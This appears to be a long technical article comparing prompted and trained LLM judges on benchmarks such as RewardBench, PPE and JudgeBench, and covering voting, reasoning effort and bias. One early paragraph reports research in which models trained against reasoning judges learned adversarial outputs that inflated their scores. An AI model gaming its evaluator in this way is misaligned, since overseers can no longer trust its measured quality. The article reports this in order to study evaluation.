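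Supporters of prompting can reply that a judge fine-tuned on human evaluations inherits the annotators' biases and inconsistencies, as *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out. A builder who knows that developers want short explanations can put that in the prompt. But somebody has to discover the preference first, and a judge trained on enough examples might learn one that nobody had written down.

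Another worry is that a reviewer may share the mistakes of the model it reviews. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most lenient judge in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, was grading answers by Gemini 3.1 Pro. They suggest that it may have favoured a model from its own family, but all the answers came from one model, so the judge may be lenient with any model's answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites research linking judges' preference for their own output to how familiar the text is and to model family. Choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore reduce the bias without removing it.

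Judges can also share an error, and *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that averaging can't remove it. Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the correct label for 553 of the 600 answers from agreement among the judges themselves, so if nearly all ten models made the same mistake, the study counted it as a correct verdict when it measured accuracy.

Relying on one judge is especially risky if another model can learn what it rewards. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained against reasoning judges learned to write adversarial outputs whose scores overstated their quality. These outputs also got inflated scores on standard benchmarks that use strong judges such as GPT-4.1. A drafting agent that keeps rewriting a reply until the reviewer passes it creates a milder form of the same risk.

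### Building a prompted review

The plain baseline is a prompt like the one in *TrustJudge* (2025), which instructs the judge to compare two responses impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, ignore their order and length, and give a short explanation followed by A, B or a tie. The judge must decide what accuracy means for each question.

A careful builder starts by choosing specific criteria and ranking them. *QED-Nano* (2026) compares five prompts for grading proofs. A strict one ranks mathematical validity first, the problem's constraints second, the marking scheme third and the reference solution last. The reference solution serves as one sufficient way to do the proof, so a different valid method still earns credit. For the tenant's reply, the reviewer might check the notice period against the agreement and the law, then the required contents, then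 the tone. With equal weights, a friendly tone could make up for a wrong date.

The judge should also solve the problem before it reads the draft. In Sun and colleagues' method, the model writes its own solution first, but the candidate responses are already in its prompt and may influence it. Solving the problem in a separate call that contains only the tenant's question and the agreement avoids this. If the answer from that call is two months and the draft's answer is one, the reviewer has a specific disagreement to investigate. The builder can also check the separate answer, which matters because a wrong one could lead the judge to reject a correct draft.

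The prompt should also ask for an exact quotation from both the draft and the agreement for each fault. A short program can then check that both quotations exist, which guards against the invented flaws that DeepSeek's researchers worried about in their proof verifier. The program can't check whether the quoted clause applies to this tenant. Biskupski and Kleber also tried a second-level judge, which reads the first judge's full output and corrects its reasoning or verdict.

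To compare two drafts, the builder should run the judge in both orders and, if the verdict changes, call it a tie or send it to a person. For a single draft, a pass or fail is often enough. If the builder wants a score, the choice of scale matters. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's test of toxicity ratings, a scale from −3 to 3 made judges rate sentences as more toxic than people did, by an average of 0.31 points after conversion to a 1–7 scale. The researchers think the judges read 0 as neutral rather than as the middle of the scale. Longer prompts that explained the scores reduced the effect.

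The builder also has to choose the reasoning effort, a setting on many models that controls how long they think before answering. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that judges were as accurate at low effort as at medium, but those judges were given the right answer. A reviewer that has to work out the answer for itself may need more effort.

Finally, the builder can combine verdicts from different models. Averaging three models brought ratings of sentiment and toxicity 35% to 37% closer to people's. For proofs, Ma and colleagues' best grader combined repeated runs and had an error of 0.93, but a single run of o3 had an error of 0.96, a difference within the margin of error.

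It helps to combine the judges' reasons as well as their votes. Qian and colleagues give an example in which a user asks how long 20 shirts take to dry in the sun if 5 shirts take 4 hours, and both responses give 16 hours. One evaluator rates the second response higher because it is clearer, another calls a tie because both are wrong, and the third calls a tie because both are equally good. A vote would produce a tie and leave out the most important point, that the shirts dry at the same time and so take 4 hours. In the example, a final judge reads the whole discussion and identifies this point.

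All of this takes money and time. If three models each solve the problem separately and then judge a pair in both orders, one review takes nine calls. Qian and colleagues consider panels of large models too expensive for large-scale use, so they trained a small judge to imitate one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend starting with short prompts, cheaper models and low reasoning effort, and using more judges when the task is subjective. The charity could send most drafts through a single inexpensive check and use the full procedure only for replies that contain a date, a sum of money or a legal threat.

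## How much training adds when the base model already reasons

The fairest way to measure how much training improves a model's judging is to test it on the same pairs before and after. Whitehouse and colleagues did this for J1 with three base models. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B are ordinary chat models, while Qwen3-32B already reasons before it answers. Each cell shows the score before and after training.

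| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE | 55.5 → 59.8 | 65.8 → 69.6 | 66.5 → 71.8 |
| RewardBench | 69.5 → 85.7 | 85.4 → 93.3 | 90.9 → 93.6 |
| RM-Bench | 54.0 → 73.4 | 69.5 → 82.7 | 88.1 → 90.3 |
| JudgeBench | 32.3 → 42.0 | 48.6 → 60.0 | 70.8 → 71.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 30.2 → 48.3 | 52.2 → 69.3 | 70.0 → 77.1 |
| Average | 48.3 → 61.8 | 64.3 → 75.0 | 77.3 → 80.8 |

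Training raised the smallest model's average by 13.5 points, Llama-3.3-70B's by 10.7 and Qwen3-32B's by 3.5. On JudgeBench, Qwen3-32B judged only two more of the 350 pairs correctly after training.

Switching the base model helped more than training the original one. Untrained Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3 across the five benchmarks, 13 points above untrained Llama-3.3-70B and 2.3 above the J1 judge built on that Llama model, though Qwen3-32B is less than half the size. It beat the trained Llama judge on three of the benchmarks, by more than 10 points on JudgeBench, but scored lower on PPE and RewardBench.

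### Why the gain shrinks

A model that starts at 77% has less room to improve than one that starts at 48%, so some of the decline in gains is to be expected. To allow for this, we can compare the share of errors that training removed, which was 26% for Llama-3.1-8B, 30% for Llama-3.3-70B and 16% for Qwen3-32B. The reasoning model still gained least, but the difference is smaller than it is in percentage points.

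RewardBench allows a closer comparison. The 32B version of RM-R1 started from Qwen2.5-32B, a chat model of the same size and from the same company as Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone cut Qwen2.5-32B's error rate by about a quarter, from 14.2% to 10.5%. J1's training cut Qwen3-32B's by 30%, from 9.1% to 6.4%. The two teams used different training data, and selecting J1 by its RewardBench score probably inflates its result slightly. Still, training reduced the reasoning model's errors on this benchmark by about the same proportion as the chat model's.

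The results across J1's three base models don't prove that reasoning made the gain smaller, because the training recipe changed too. The two Llama judges were trained only to pick the better of two responses, while the Qwen judge in this comparison is the multitask one. On PPE Correctness, the Qwen judge trained only on pairs gained 8.1 points over the base model, and the multitask judge gained 10.3. Qwen3-32B might therefore have gained even less than 3.5 points on average with a recipe closer to the Llama one.

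### The benchmark where the gain grows

The pattern is reversed on PPE Correctness, where training added 4.5 points to Llama-3.1-8B, 7.2 to Llama-3.3-70B and 10.3 to Qwen3-32B. The benchmark has about 12,700 pairs, too many for sampling error to explain these differences.

One possible reason is that the same improvement in judging helps a stronger problem-solver more. Sun and colleagues found that judges often misjudge answers to problems they can solve. Suppose training cuts the rate of these errors from 35% to 15%. If a judge guesses on everything it can't solve, one that can solve half the problems gains 10 points of accuracy, from 57.5% to 67.5%, while one that can solve 90% gains 18, from 63.5% to 81.5%. J1's developers did not report how many of the problems each base model could solve, so this explanation remains a guess.

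Another possible reason is that Qwen3-32B's starting score on PPE Correctness is too low. It scored 66.5%, less than a point above Llama-3.3-70B, even though it led the Llama model by 22 points on JudgeBench, which also pairs right answers with wrong ones. On the GPQA science questions it scored 53.6%, barely better than guessing and well below the Llama model's 61.2%. Untrained Qwen3-32B also scored higher on JudgeBench than on PPE Correctness, although JudgeBench's two-order scoring is stricter, while Llama-3.3-70B, o1-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and J1's own judges all scored higher on PPE Correctness.

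The limit on output length may be partly responsible. Whitehouse and colleagues cut every judge off at 4,096 tokens, so a reasoning model still working through a hard science question at that point would never reach a verdict. Training can teach a judge to finish sooner, as it did for J1's Llama judges, whose reasoning settled at about 500 tokens. Raising the limit could give the untrained model the same benefit. However, the limit can't easily explain Qwen3-32B's strong results on JudgeBench, where the questions are also hard.

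If the base model's true score on PPE Correctness were 75%, its average would rise to about 78.1 and the gain from training would fall from 3.5 points to about 2.7.

The table also has a small error in untrained Qwen3-32B's overall PPE score, which is the mean of its Correctness and Preference scores. Both the October 2025 paper and the conference poster list it as 66.5, the same as the Correctness score, but report that J1 improved on it by 5.1 points. J1 scored 71.8, so the base score should be 66.7. The correction changes the five-benchmark average by only 0.04 points.

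Neither document gives Preference scores for these two models, but correcting the error helps in working them out. J1's overall score of 71.8 and Correctness score of 76.8 imply 66.8 on Preference. The base model's Preference score is 66.9 if its overall score is 66.7, or 66.5 if the printed figure is right. Either way, training barely helped Qwen3-32B predict which answer people on Chatbot Arena would vote for. All or nearly all of its improvement on PPE came from questions with a checkable answer.

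### J1 against o3 and DeepSeek-R1

J1's Qwen judge averaged 80.8, the highest of the models its developers tested, compared with 78.4 for DeepSeek-R1 and 77.4 for o3. Before any training on judging, Qwen3-32B averaged 77.3, about level with o3.

| Judge | PPE | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 on Qwen3-32B | 71.8 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 66.5 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 70.0 |
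| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| o3 | 72.1 | 86.4 | 86.1 | 75.7 | 66.8 |

J1 leads o3 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval, but trails it by 4.3 points, or 15 pairs, on JudgeBench. The two score almost the same on PPE.

The average gives FollowBenchEval's 205 pairs the same weight as PPE's 22,900. J1 leads o3 by 21 pairs on FollowBenchEval, which is probably more than luck, but those 21 pairs account for about 2.1 points of its 3.4-point overall lead. Another 1.4 points come from RewardBench, which J1's developers used to select their model. The differences between J1 and o3 on RM-Bench and JudgeBench almost cancel out.

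The ranking changes with the benchmarks included:

| Benchmarks in the average | J1 on Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B, untrained | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 80.8 | 77.3 | 78.4 | 77.4 |
| Without RewardBench | 77.7 | 73.9 | 75.4 | 75.2 |
| Without FollowBenchEval | 81.8 | 79.1 | 80.1 | 80.1 |
| Without either | 77.8 | 75.1 | 76.6 | 78.0 |

With both benchmarks removed, o3 and J1 are effectively tied. Weighting each benchmark by its number of pairs makes PPE about three-quarters of the total, and J1 then leads o3 by about 1 point and R1 by about 0.2. None of these averages is correct, and a builder should give most weight to the benchmark closest to the job. For the housing charity, that might be FollowBenchEval, since the charity's reviewer has to check replies against a list of requirements.

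J1's advantage on RewardBench comes from the safety pairs, where it scored 90.5% against o3's 79.8%, and the hard chat pairs, where it scored 89.5% against 80.5%. The RM-R1 paper reports that o3 tends to put helpfulness ahead of safety, so stating a refusal policy in o3's prompt might close some of the safety gap without any training.

The comparison still makes a good case for training, because J1's judge, with 32 billion parameters, is about as accurate as DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion. But Qian and colleagues note that J1's developers have released neither the code nor the trained models, so a builder who wants this judge would have to reproduce the training.

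### JudgeLRM's win over DeepSeek-R1

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning alone. In *JudgeLRM*, they report that the 7B judge outperforms DeepSeek-R1, a model almost a hundred times its size.

JudgeLRM learned from JudgeLM, a set of 100,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 had given each of two answers a score from 1 to 10. If GPT-4 scored two answers 8 and 5, a judge that gives the same scores gets a reward of 4.2: 1 point for correct formatting, 2 for putting the answers in the right order, 1 for matching the scores exactly and 0.2 for separating them by at least as much as GPT-4 did. Scores of 7 and 5 get 3.6, because the order is right and the scores are close. Scores of 5 and 8 get −0.5.

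The claim about DeepSeek-R1 is based on PandaLM's test set, about 1,000 comparisons that people labelled as a win, a loss or a tie. Agreement in this table is the share of items on which the judge matched the label. F1 combines precision, which falls when a judge predicts an outcome wrongly, with recall, which falls when it misses cases of that outcome. The published figures appear to be averages over the three outcomes.

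| Judge | Agreement | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on JudgeLM | 73.6 | 67.3 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3 | 74.9 | 75.7 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 |

JudgeLRM-7B and R1 are roughly level on this test. JudgeLRM-7B leads on F1 by 2.6 points (the abstract gives 2.79), while R1 has slightly higher agreement and higher precision. If the F1 score is an average over the three outcomes, ties count for a third of it, although they make up only about 10% of the items. JudgeLRM reports that its judge beats R1 on every measure when ties are left out. But the agreement scores differ by only about four items, and the margin of error on a test of this size is about 2.6 points either way.

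Training raised JudgeLRM's agreement here by 14 points over its base model, and by almost 5 points over ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The JudgeLRM paper attributes the advantage over fine-tuning to reasoning, because it was larger in categories where more questions need reasoning to judge. That trend is based on only five categories, so it is suggestive at best.

The result doesn't carry over to other benchmarks. In the RM-R1 comparison by Chen and colleagues, JudgeLRM scored 75.2% on RewardBench, 64.7% on RM-Bench and 53.1% on RMB. Its average of 64.3 is the lowest of about 27 models in the table. In J1's tests, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.6% on RewardBench and 88.6% on RM-Bench, 15 and 24 points higher than JudgeLRM.

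The difference probably comes from the test sets. PandaLM's questions cover everyday uses such as office work, entertainment and searching for information, and many of the bad answers are easy to spot. In one example from the JudgeLRM paper, a user wants study notes on American history. One answer repeats that the country has had a "tumultuous and tumultuous" past, and the other lists 14 dated events, so a judge doesn't need much knowledge to choose the second. The answers in each RM-Bench pair differ by subtle errors, and RewardBench includes code with small bugs and requests that a model should refuse. JudgeLRM learned to reproduce GPT-4's ratings of fairly ordinary answers, which prepared it well for PandaLM but not for the harder tests.

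### JudgePanel's comparison of twelve judges

In August 2026, Qian and colleagues, who developed JudgePanel, tested JudgeLRM alongside 11 other judges. Four of the 12 were prompted general models and eight were specialised judges. The tests were JudgeBench (here all 620 pairs, including those by Claude), RewardBench, RM-Bench and 16,038 human votes from PPE. Qian and colleagues conclude that specialised judges don't consistently beat general models, and that reinforcement learning is insufficient without good supervised training first.

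To train their own judge, they had a panel of strong models discuss pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and kept the 8,500 of 20,000 samples in which the panel reached the same verdict as the human voter. This suggests that the panel matched the human vote less than half the time when ties were possible.

A single Qwen3-14B model then learned to write the whole discussion, playing each evaluator in turn. Reinforcement learning followed, with rewards for the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. A correct verdict earned 1, and a wrong one could still earn partial credit, such as 0.5 if most of the simulated evaluators were right at the start and 0.3 if only a minority was. The judge lost 0.3 on the efficiency reward if a majority started out right but the discussion ended in a wrong verdict. Training also shifted weight towards whichever of the four rewards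 was furthest from its target.

The table shows some of the results. The average rank covers all 12 judges and two versions of JudgePanel, and a lower number is better.

| Judge | JudgeBench | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE votes | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 57.7 | 78.8 | 65.7 | 38.1 | 11.0 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 55.8 | 76.3 | 66.5 | 37.8 | 12.2 |
| CompassJudger2-7B | 63.4 | 89.2 | 75.3 | 40.3 | 6.2 |
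| Think-J 32B | 63.7 | 90.5 | 79.8 | 40.2 | 5.2 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 65.8 | 90.5 | 74.5 | 40.5 | 5.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 63.1 | 84.5 | 73.6 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B, prompted | 67.1 | 89.9 | 85.2 | 42.9 | 3.8 |
| JudgePanel 14B | 74.5 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 45.6 | 2.0 |

The best of the 12 was a general reasoning model, the Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning. It outscored every specialised judge on JudgeBench, RM-Bench and the PPE votes, and trailed the best of them by less than a point on RewardBench. This suggests that a builder shouldn't assume a specialised judge is better. But specialisation helped at smaller sizes. CompassJudger2-7B, which went through supervised training and reinforcement learning, beat prompted Qwen2.5-7B on all four tests, by about 10 points on RewardBench and RM-Bench.

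Qian and colleagues did not include J1 or RM-R1 in their comparison, and the specialised judges they tested sometimes did worse than in other papers. DeepSeek-GRM scored 79.2% on RewardBench, against 86.0% in its developers' own tests, and Skywork-Critic scored 90.5%, against 93.3% in J1's table. The R1-distilled Llama model scored 89.9%, against 86.9% in J1's table. Together, these differences favour the general model. Qian and colleagues left out any answers they couldn't parse, and this or the choice of prompt may explain some of the differences.

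The PPE scores are all below 50%, probably because of ties. Ties make up about 36% of the votes, so a judge that always names a winner can score no more than 64% on the full set. Llama-3.3-70B scored 65.9% on the pairs without ties. If it got every tie wrong, it would score about 42% on the full set, almost exactly the 41.7% that Qian and colleagues report. JudgePanel learned from discussions that sometimes end in a tie, so part of its lead on PPE may come from tied pairs that the other judges could not get right.

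### Is reinforcement learning alone insufficient?

The claim that judges need supervised training before reinforcement learning rests on the two JudgeLRM models. JudgeLRM-7B did worse than its base model on three of the four tests, despite having beaten that model by 14 points on PandaLM. But the poor results show a weakness in JudgeLRM's training data at least as much as one in the method. J1's 8B judge, also trained by reinforcement learning alone, scored 9 points higher than JudgeLRM-7B on RewardBench and 7 points higher on RM-Bench, though J1's developers ran those tests.

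JudgePanel's own training gives better evidence for starting with supervised examples. On RM-Bench, the Qwen3-14B model rose from 72.3% to 83.8% after learning from the panel's discussions, then to 87.5% after reinforcement learning. On RewardBench, it rose from 86.2% to 89.5% and then to 91.3%. Supervised training therefore supplied most of the gain on both benchmarks. The choice of examples also mattered, since training on one model's reasoning instead of a panel's discussion reached only 77.6% on RM-Bench.

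Those gains depend heavily on the starting score, and the published starting scores conflict. Qian and colleagues, who also trained a 32B version, report that untrained Qwen3-32B scored 74.5% on RM-Bench. Whitehouse and colleagues measured the same model on the same benchmark at 88.1%. The most likely explanation is that only one team let the model reason before answering, since Qwen3 models can answer with or without reasoning. Reasoning also made a large difference to the smaller Qwen3-4B in Jayarao and colleagues' experiments.

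| Qwen3-32B on RM-Bench | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, as Qian and colleagues measured it | 74.5 |
| Untrained, as Whitehouse and colleagues measured it | 88.1 |
| After JudgePanel's training | 89.2 |
| After J1's training | 90.3 |

JudgePanel's training added almost 15 points measured from the lower starting score, but about 1 point measured from the higher one. The second figure is rough because the two teams' scoring rules differ, but a builder who saw only the first would greatly overestimate the value of training. J1's judge, which was never trained to copy a teacher's judgements, scored about a point higher than JudgePanel's on both RM-Bench and RewardBench, so a base model that already reasons may not need the supervised stage.

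JudgePanel also compares its 14B judge with the prompted panel that taught it. The panel, whose models total 260 billion parameters, scored 94.5% on RewardBench, and the 14B judge scored 91.3%. On the PPE votes, the gap was less than a point.

### Newer frontier models

The strongest prompted models in these comparisons are now old. J1's developers tested o3 and DeepSeek-R1, both from the first half of 2025. JudgePanel's paper appeared in August 2026, but the best single general model it covers is a Llama model trained on R1's reasoning. The newest frontier model that any of these teams compared with a trained judge is Claude Opus 4, from May 2025. Xu et al. report that their tool-using 8B judge performed comparably to Opus 4 when choosing among several responses.

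Studies by Gonzalez and colleagues and by Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested newer prompted models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5, but neither included a judge trained the way J1 or RM-R1 was. The J1 and JudgePanel papers use older benchmarks rather than RewardBench 2. On the original RewardBench, J1 scores 93.6%, which leaves little room for any judge to show an advantage.

Whether training an open model beats prompting a frontier model depends on how far the open model trails before training. A stronger frontier model doesn't necessarily make prompting better, because developers can also start from a better open model. Untrained Qwen3-32B, which already reasons, trailed o3 by only 0.1 points and DeepSeek-R1 by 1.1 on the average of five benchmarks. J1's training added about 3.5 points, which put the model ahead of both. If an open model trailed today's best rented model by 8 points,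 the same gain would leave it well behind.

The housing charity can measure this gap before it pays for any training. It could collect a few hundred past drafts that its staff have already checked, then have an open reasoning model and the best rented one review them with the same prompt and a generous limit on reasoning length.

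## Whether more computation at test time closes the gap

Developers can also improve a judge by using more computation on each verdict, either by letting it reason for longer or by having it judge the same item many times and combining the results. Neither method needs training, so if they helped a prompted judge as much as training does, there would be little reason to train one. But the extra computation has to be repeated for every review.

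### What 32 votes add

Liu and colleagues reported that 8 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's average score across four benchmarks by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 for the judge that picks a winner. With 32 votes and the meta reward model, DeepSeek-GRM gained 4.9 points.

These gains are measured against one sampled attempt, in which the judge chooses its words partly at random. A judge can also work greedily, always taking the most probable next word, so that it gives the same output on every run. Every judge in the table did better with a greedy attempt than with a single sampled one.

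| Judge (all trained, 27B) | One sampled attempt | One greedy attempt | 8 votes | 32 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | 67.9 | 69.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with the meta reward model | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered critiques only | 67.8 | 68.8 | 69.3 | – |
| Critique plus a separate number | 68.5 | 68.7 | 68.8 | – |
| Picks a winner | 67.0 | 67.8 | 67.6 | – |

Compared with a greedy attempt, 8 votes added 0.7 points to DeepSeek-GRM and 32 votes added 1.1. The judge that picks a winner lost 0.2. Most of DeepSeek-GRM's 2.7-point gain over a sampled attempt with 8 votes therefore came from recovering the 2 points it had lost to sampling. More than half of that loss was on RMB, where its score fell from 69.0% to 64.4% with sampling and rose to 69.5% with 8 votes. Still, some providers don't let users turn sampling off for their reasoning models, so a sampled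 attempt is the fair baseline for those models.

Reinforcement learning added little to the gain from voting over greedy decoding, though it was expected to make voting more useful. With 8 votes, the judge trained only to imitate filtered critiques gained 0.5 points, and the judge that also went through reinforcement learning gained 0.7.

The difference between 2.7 and 0.6 also isn't evidence that voting helps a trained judge more than a prompted one, because both judges had the same kind of training. Neither the DeepSeek paper nor the J1 paper reports voting results for an untrained model. The best evidence on prompted judges comes from Ma and colleagues' proof grader, which gained almost nothing from combining repeated runs.

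Someone who prompts a judge to pick a winner can, with little extra computation, weight each vote by the probability the model gave to its verdict instead of counting all votes equally. A 95% "B" then counts for more than a 55% "B". With 8 votes, this raised the score of DeepSeek's judge that picks a winner from 67.6 to 68.1. It works only if the provider reveals the probabilities.

J1's results are similar. Whitehouse and colleagues sampled 32 verdicts per pair and took the majority. On PPE Correctness, the 70B judge rose from 72.9% to 73.7% and the 8B judge from 59.2% to 61.9%. Accuracy improved most on mathematics, by 2.1 points for the 70B judge and 6.6 for the 8B judge. The 70B judge didn't improve on instruction following.

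### Why voting gives so little

If p is the chance that one vote is right, and the errors are independent, the majority of 32 votes is right with probability

$$\sum_{k=17}^{32}\binom{32}{k}p^k(1-p)^{32-k}+\frac{1}{2}\binom{32}{16}p^{16}(1-p)^{16}$$

where the last term gives half credit for a 16–16 tie. At 72.9%, the result is 99.7%. J1 reached 73.7%, so its errors must be far from independent. When it gets a pair wrong, it usually gets the same pair wrong again.

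Suppose the housing charity's reviewer compares two drafts in each of three cases:

- **Copied date.** The worse draft gives a date that doesn't match the tenancy agreement in the prompt. The judge usually notices but sometimes skims, so it is right in 80% of attempts.
- **Unfamiliar rule.** The answer depends on a local rule that the judge doesn't know. It guesses, and is right in 50% of attempts.
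- **Outdated rule.** The law has changed since the judge's training, and the judge usually applies the old version. It is right in only 20% of attempts.

| Case | One attempt | Majority of 8 | Majority of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied date | 80% | 96.7% | over 99.9% |
| Unfamiliar rule | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Outdated rule | 20% | 3.3% | under 0.1% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting corrects the careless mistake, doesn't change the guess, and makes the error caused by the misconception almost certain, so average accuracy across the three pairs stays the same. If every pair in a benchmark were like one of these three, a gain of 0.8 points would mean that pairs with careless mistakes, like the copied date, outnumbered pairs with misconceptions, like the outdated rule, by only four in every hundred.

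J1's results with the two responses shown in both orders are direct evidence that errors repeat. On PPE Correctness, the 70B judge was right in both orders on 61.2% of pairs, changed its verdict with the order on 21.9%, and was wrong both times on the remaining 16.9%. If its errors in the two orders were independent, it would have been wrong both times on only about 7.5%.

Many of the repeated errors come from missing knowledge. On PPE Correctness, 32 votes raised DeepSeek-GRM's score by only 0.6 points, while putting the correct answer in the prompt raised it by more than 30. On the coding pairs, it scored 49.9% even with 32 votes. Liu and colleagues also examined ten wrong verdicts from each benchmark and found that the judge mostly failed on responses that were too complex for it or that needed counting, pattern matching or expert knowledge. In a few cases, the person checking disagreed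 with the benchmark's label, which more votes cannot correct.

The mathematics results fit this explanation. A majority vote corrects occasional arithmetic slips by a judge that can otherwise solve the problem. The smaller J1 judge probably makes more of these slips, so it gains more.

A split vote can still be a useful warning. With 8 votes, the judge would split 4–4 or 5–3 on the unfamiliar rule about 71% of the time, and the charity could send those drafts to a member of staff. Votes on the copied date and the outdated rule would each split that closely only about 20% of the time. For the outdated rule, the vote would look decisive in the other 80% of cases and would almost always be wrong.

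### Averaging breaks ties

Repeated sampling helped much more when J1 scored each response separately. When Whitehouse and colleagues averaged 32 scores per response, the 70B pointwise judge improved from 65.0% to 74.8% on PPE Correctness and from 50.6% to 65.1% on the Chatbot Arena votes.

Much of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, which count as errors, because averages over many attempts are rarely equal. The 70B judge tied on 13.7% of the PPE Correctness pairs in a single attempt, so breaking those ties at random would have raised its accuracy to about 71.9%. The remaining 2.9 points of the gain are a better estimate of how much the extra attempts improved its judgement. That is still more than the pairwise judge gained, and the pointwise judge finished about a point ahead of the pairwise one.

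The 81.9% score for coding, 21 points above a single attempt, is probably a misprint. In the paper's other rows, the overall score is close to the average of the five subject scores. Given the overall score of 74.8% and the other four subject scores, the coding score would be about 67%.

Ties also affect how much training appears to help. The untrained 8B model scored 42.9% as a pointwise judge on PPE Correctness and tied on 25.1% of pairs. After training, it scored 53.8% and tied on 9.4%. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the scores become about 55.5% and 58.5%, which reduces the gain from 10.9 points to 3. On JudgeBench, the same adjustment reduces the gain from 11.4 points to 2.

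Training therefore mostly taught this judge to avoid equal scores. A prompted judge could get much of the same benefit from averaging several scores, or from a prompt that asks for one decimal place and forbids equal scores. The 70B results suggest that averaging would break ties somewhat better than a coin toss, but Whitehouse and colleagues averaged only the trained judges' scores, so we don't know how much an untrained model would gain. A builder reviewing a single draft has no ties to break and can expect less benefit.

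### Many attempts against a stronger model

Liu and colleagues conclude that sampling a small judge repeatedly can beat using a bigger one. On RewardBench, their 27B judge scored 88.5% with 32 votes, against 88.4% for a single greedy attempt by a judge built on the 671B DeepSeek-V3. With the meta reward model and 8 votes, the 27B judge reached 89.8%.

The larger judge had less training, though, because the developers couldn't afford reinforcement learning for it and instead fine-tuned it on 50,000 filtered critiques. The small judge also wasn't cheaper to run. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so if the outputs are equally long, 32 attempts by the 27B model take more than 20 times as much arithmetic as one attempt by the larger model. Attempts can run in parallel, so 8 take little longer than one, but the user still pays for all 8.

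Even with 32 votes, DeepSeek-GRM scored just below GPT-4o's single pass on the four-benchmark average. It overtook GPT-4o only with the meta reward model, which improved on voting by more than voting had improved on a greedy attempt. The meta reward model helped most on PPE's instruction-following pairs, where the score rose from 61.0% to 70.4%, about two-thirds of its total gain on PPE Correctness. The comparison with prompted models is uneven, though, because the meta reward model needs its own training, so it isn't available to someone who only prompts, and GPT-4o got no extra attempts.

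DeepSeek-R1, the prompted model, scored 76.5% on PPE Correctness in one pass, 3.6 points above J1's 70B judge before voting. Voting over 32 attempts by J1 narrowed the gap by 0.8 points. At about 500 tokens per attempt, J1 wrote some 16,000 tokens per pair, roughly four times the 4,096-token limit on a single output in these tests. R1's one long piece of reasoning was still more accurate than J1's 32 short ones, although R1's size and knowledge may matter more than how long it reasons.

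### Longer reasoning in one pass

The effect of reasoning is easiest to see when the model and the task stay the same. Shen and colleagues kept both fixed when they asked Qwen3-14B to estimate an agent's progress. The table compares its error (lower is better) with that of a small scalar model trained on the same environment.

| Environment | Prompted, no reasoning | Prompted, reasoning | Trained on that environment | Share of the gap closed |
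|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 0.542 | 0.371 | 0.305 | 72% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 29% |
| AlfWorld (household tasks) | 0.395 | 0.370 | 0.212 | 14% |

Reasoning helped in all three environments, but it came close to replacing training in only one. ScienceWorld has tasks such as finding the melting point of lead, where the judge must work out which steps achieve the goal. AlfWorld's tasks, such as putting a hot mug in a cabinet, are simpler and may leave the judge little to work out.

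The researchers' definition of progress probably matters too. On a successful run, true progress is the fraction of the expert's steps completed so far, so an agent that has taken 3 of the expert's 6 steps scores 0.5. A model trained on thousands of such runs learns how many steps a task usually takes. A prompted judge has to guess that number, and reasoning for longer doesn't provide the missing information.

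On RewardBench, reasoning seems to add more to a prompted judge than to a trained one. It added more than 10 points to the small prompted model that Jayarao and colleagues tested. J1's 8B judge beat a version trained without reasoning by only 3.1 points, and RM-R1's 32B judge did so by only 0.5. The comparison is rough because these judges differ in size and starting score. Training on verdicts may already teach a model some of what it would otherwise have to reason out, which would explain the smaller gains.

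Turning reasoning on is a bigger change than making it longer. Chen and colleagues tested RM-R1 with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, but they applied each limit during both training and testing. A judge trained with 8,192 tokens had practised long reasoning, while one trained with 512 had learned to finish early. The results can therefore help a builder choose a limit before training, but they don't show how a finished judge would perform with more room to think. Testing that would require keeping the judge fixed and changing only the limit at test time.

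Changing the reasoning-effort setting on a prompted model comes closer to this test because the model stays the same. On JudgeBench, o3-mini judged 15 more pairs correctly at high effort than at medium, which could be luck. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges did no better at medium effort than at low, but they were given the correct answer. The small gain for o3-mini is a reason to test a higher setting when the reviewer has to work out the notice period itself.

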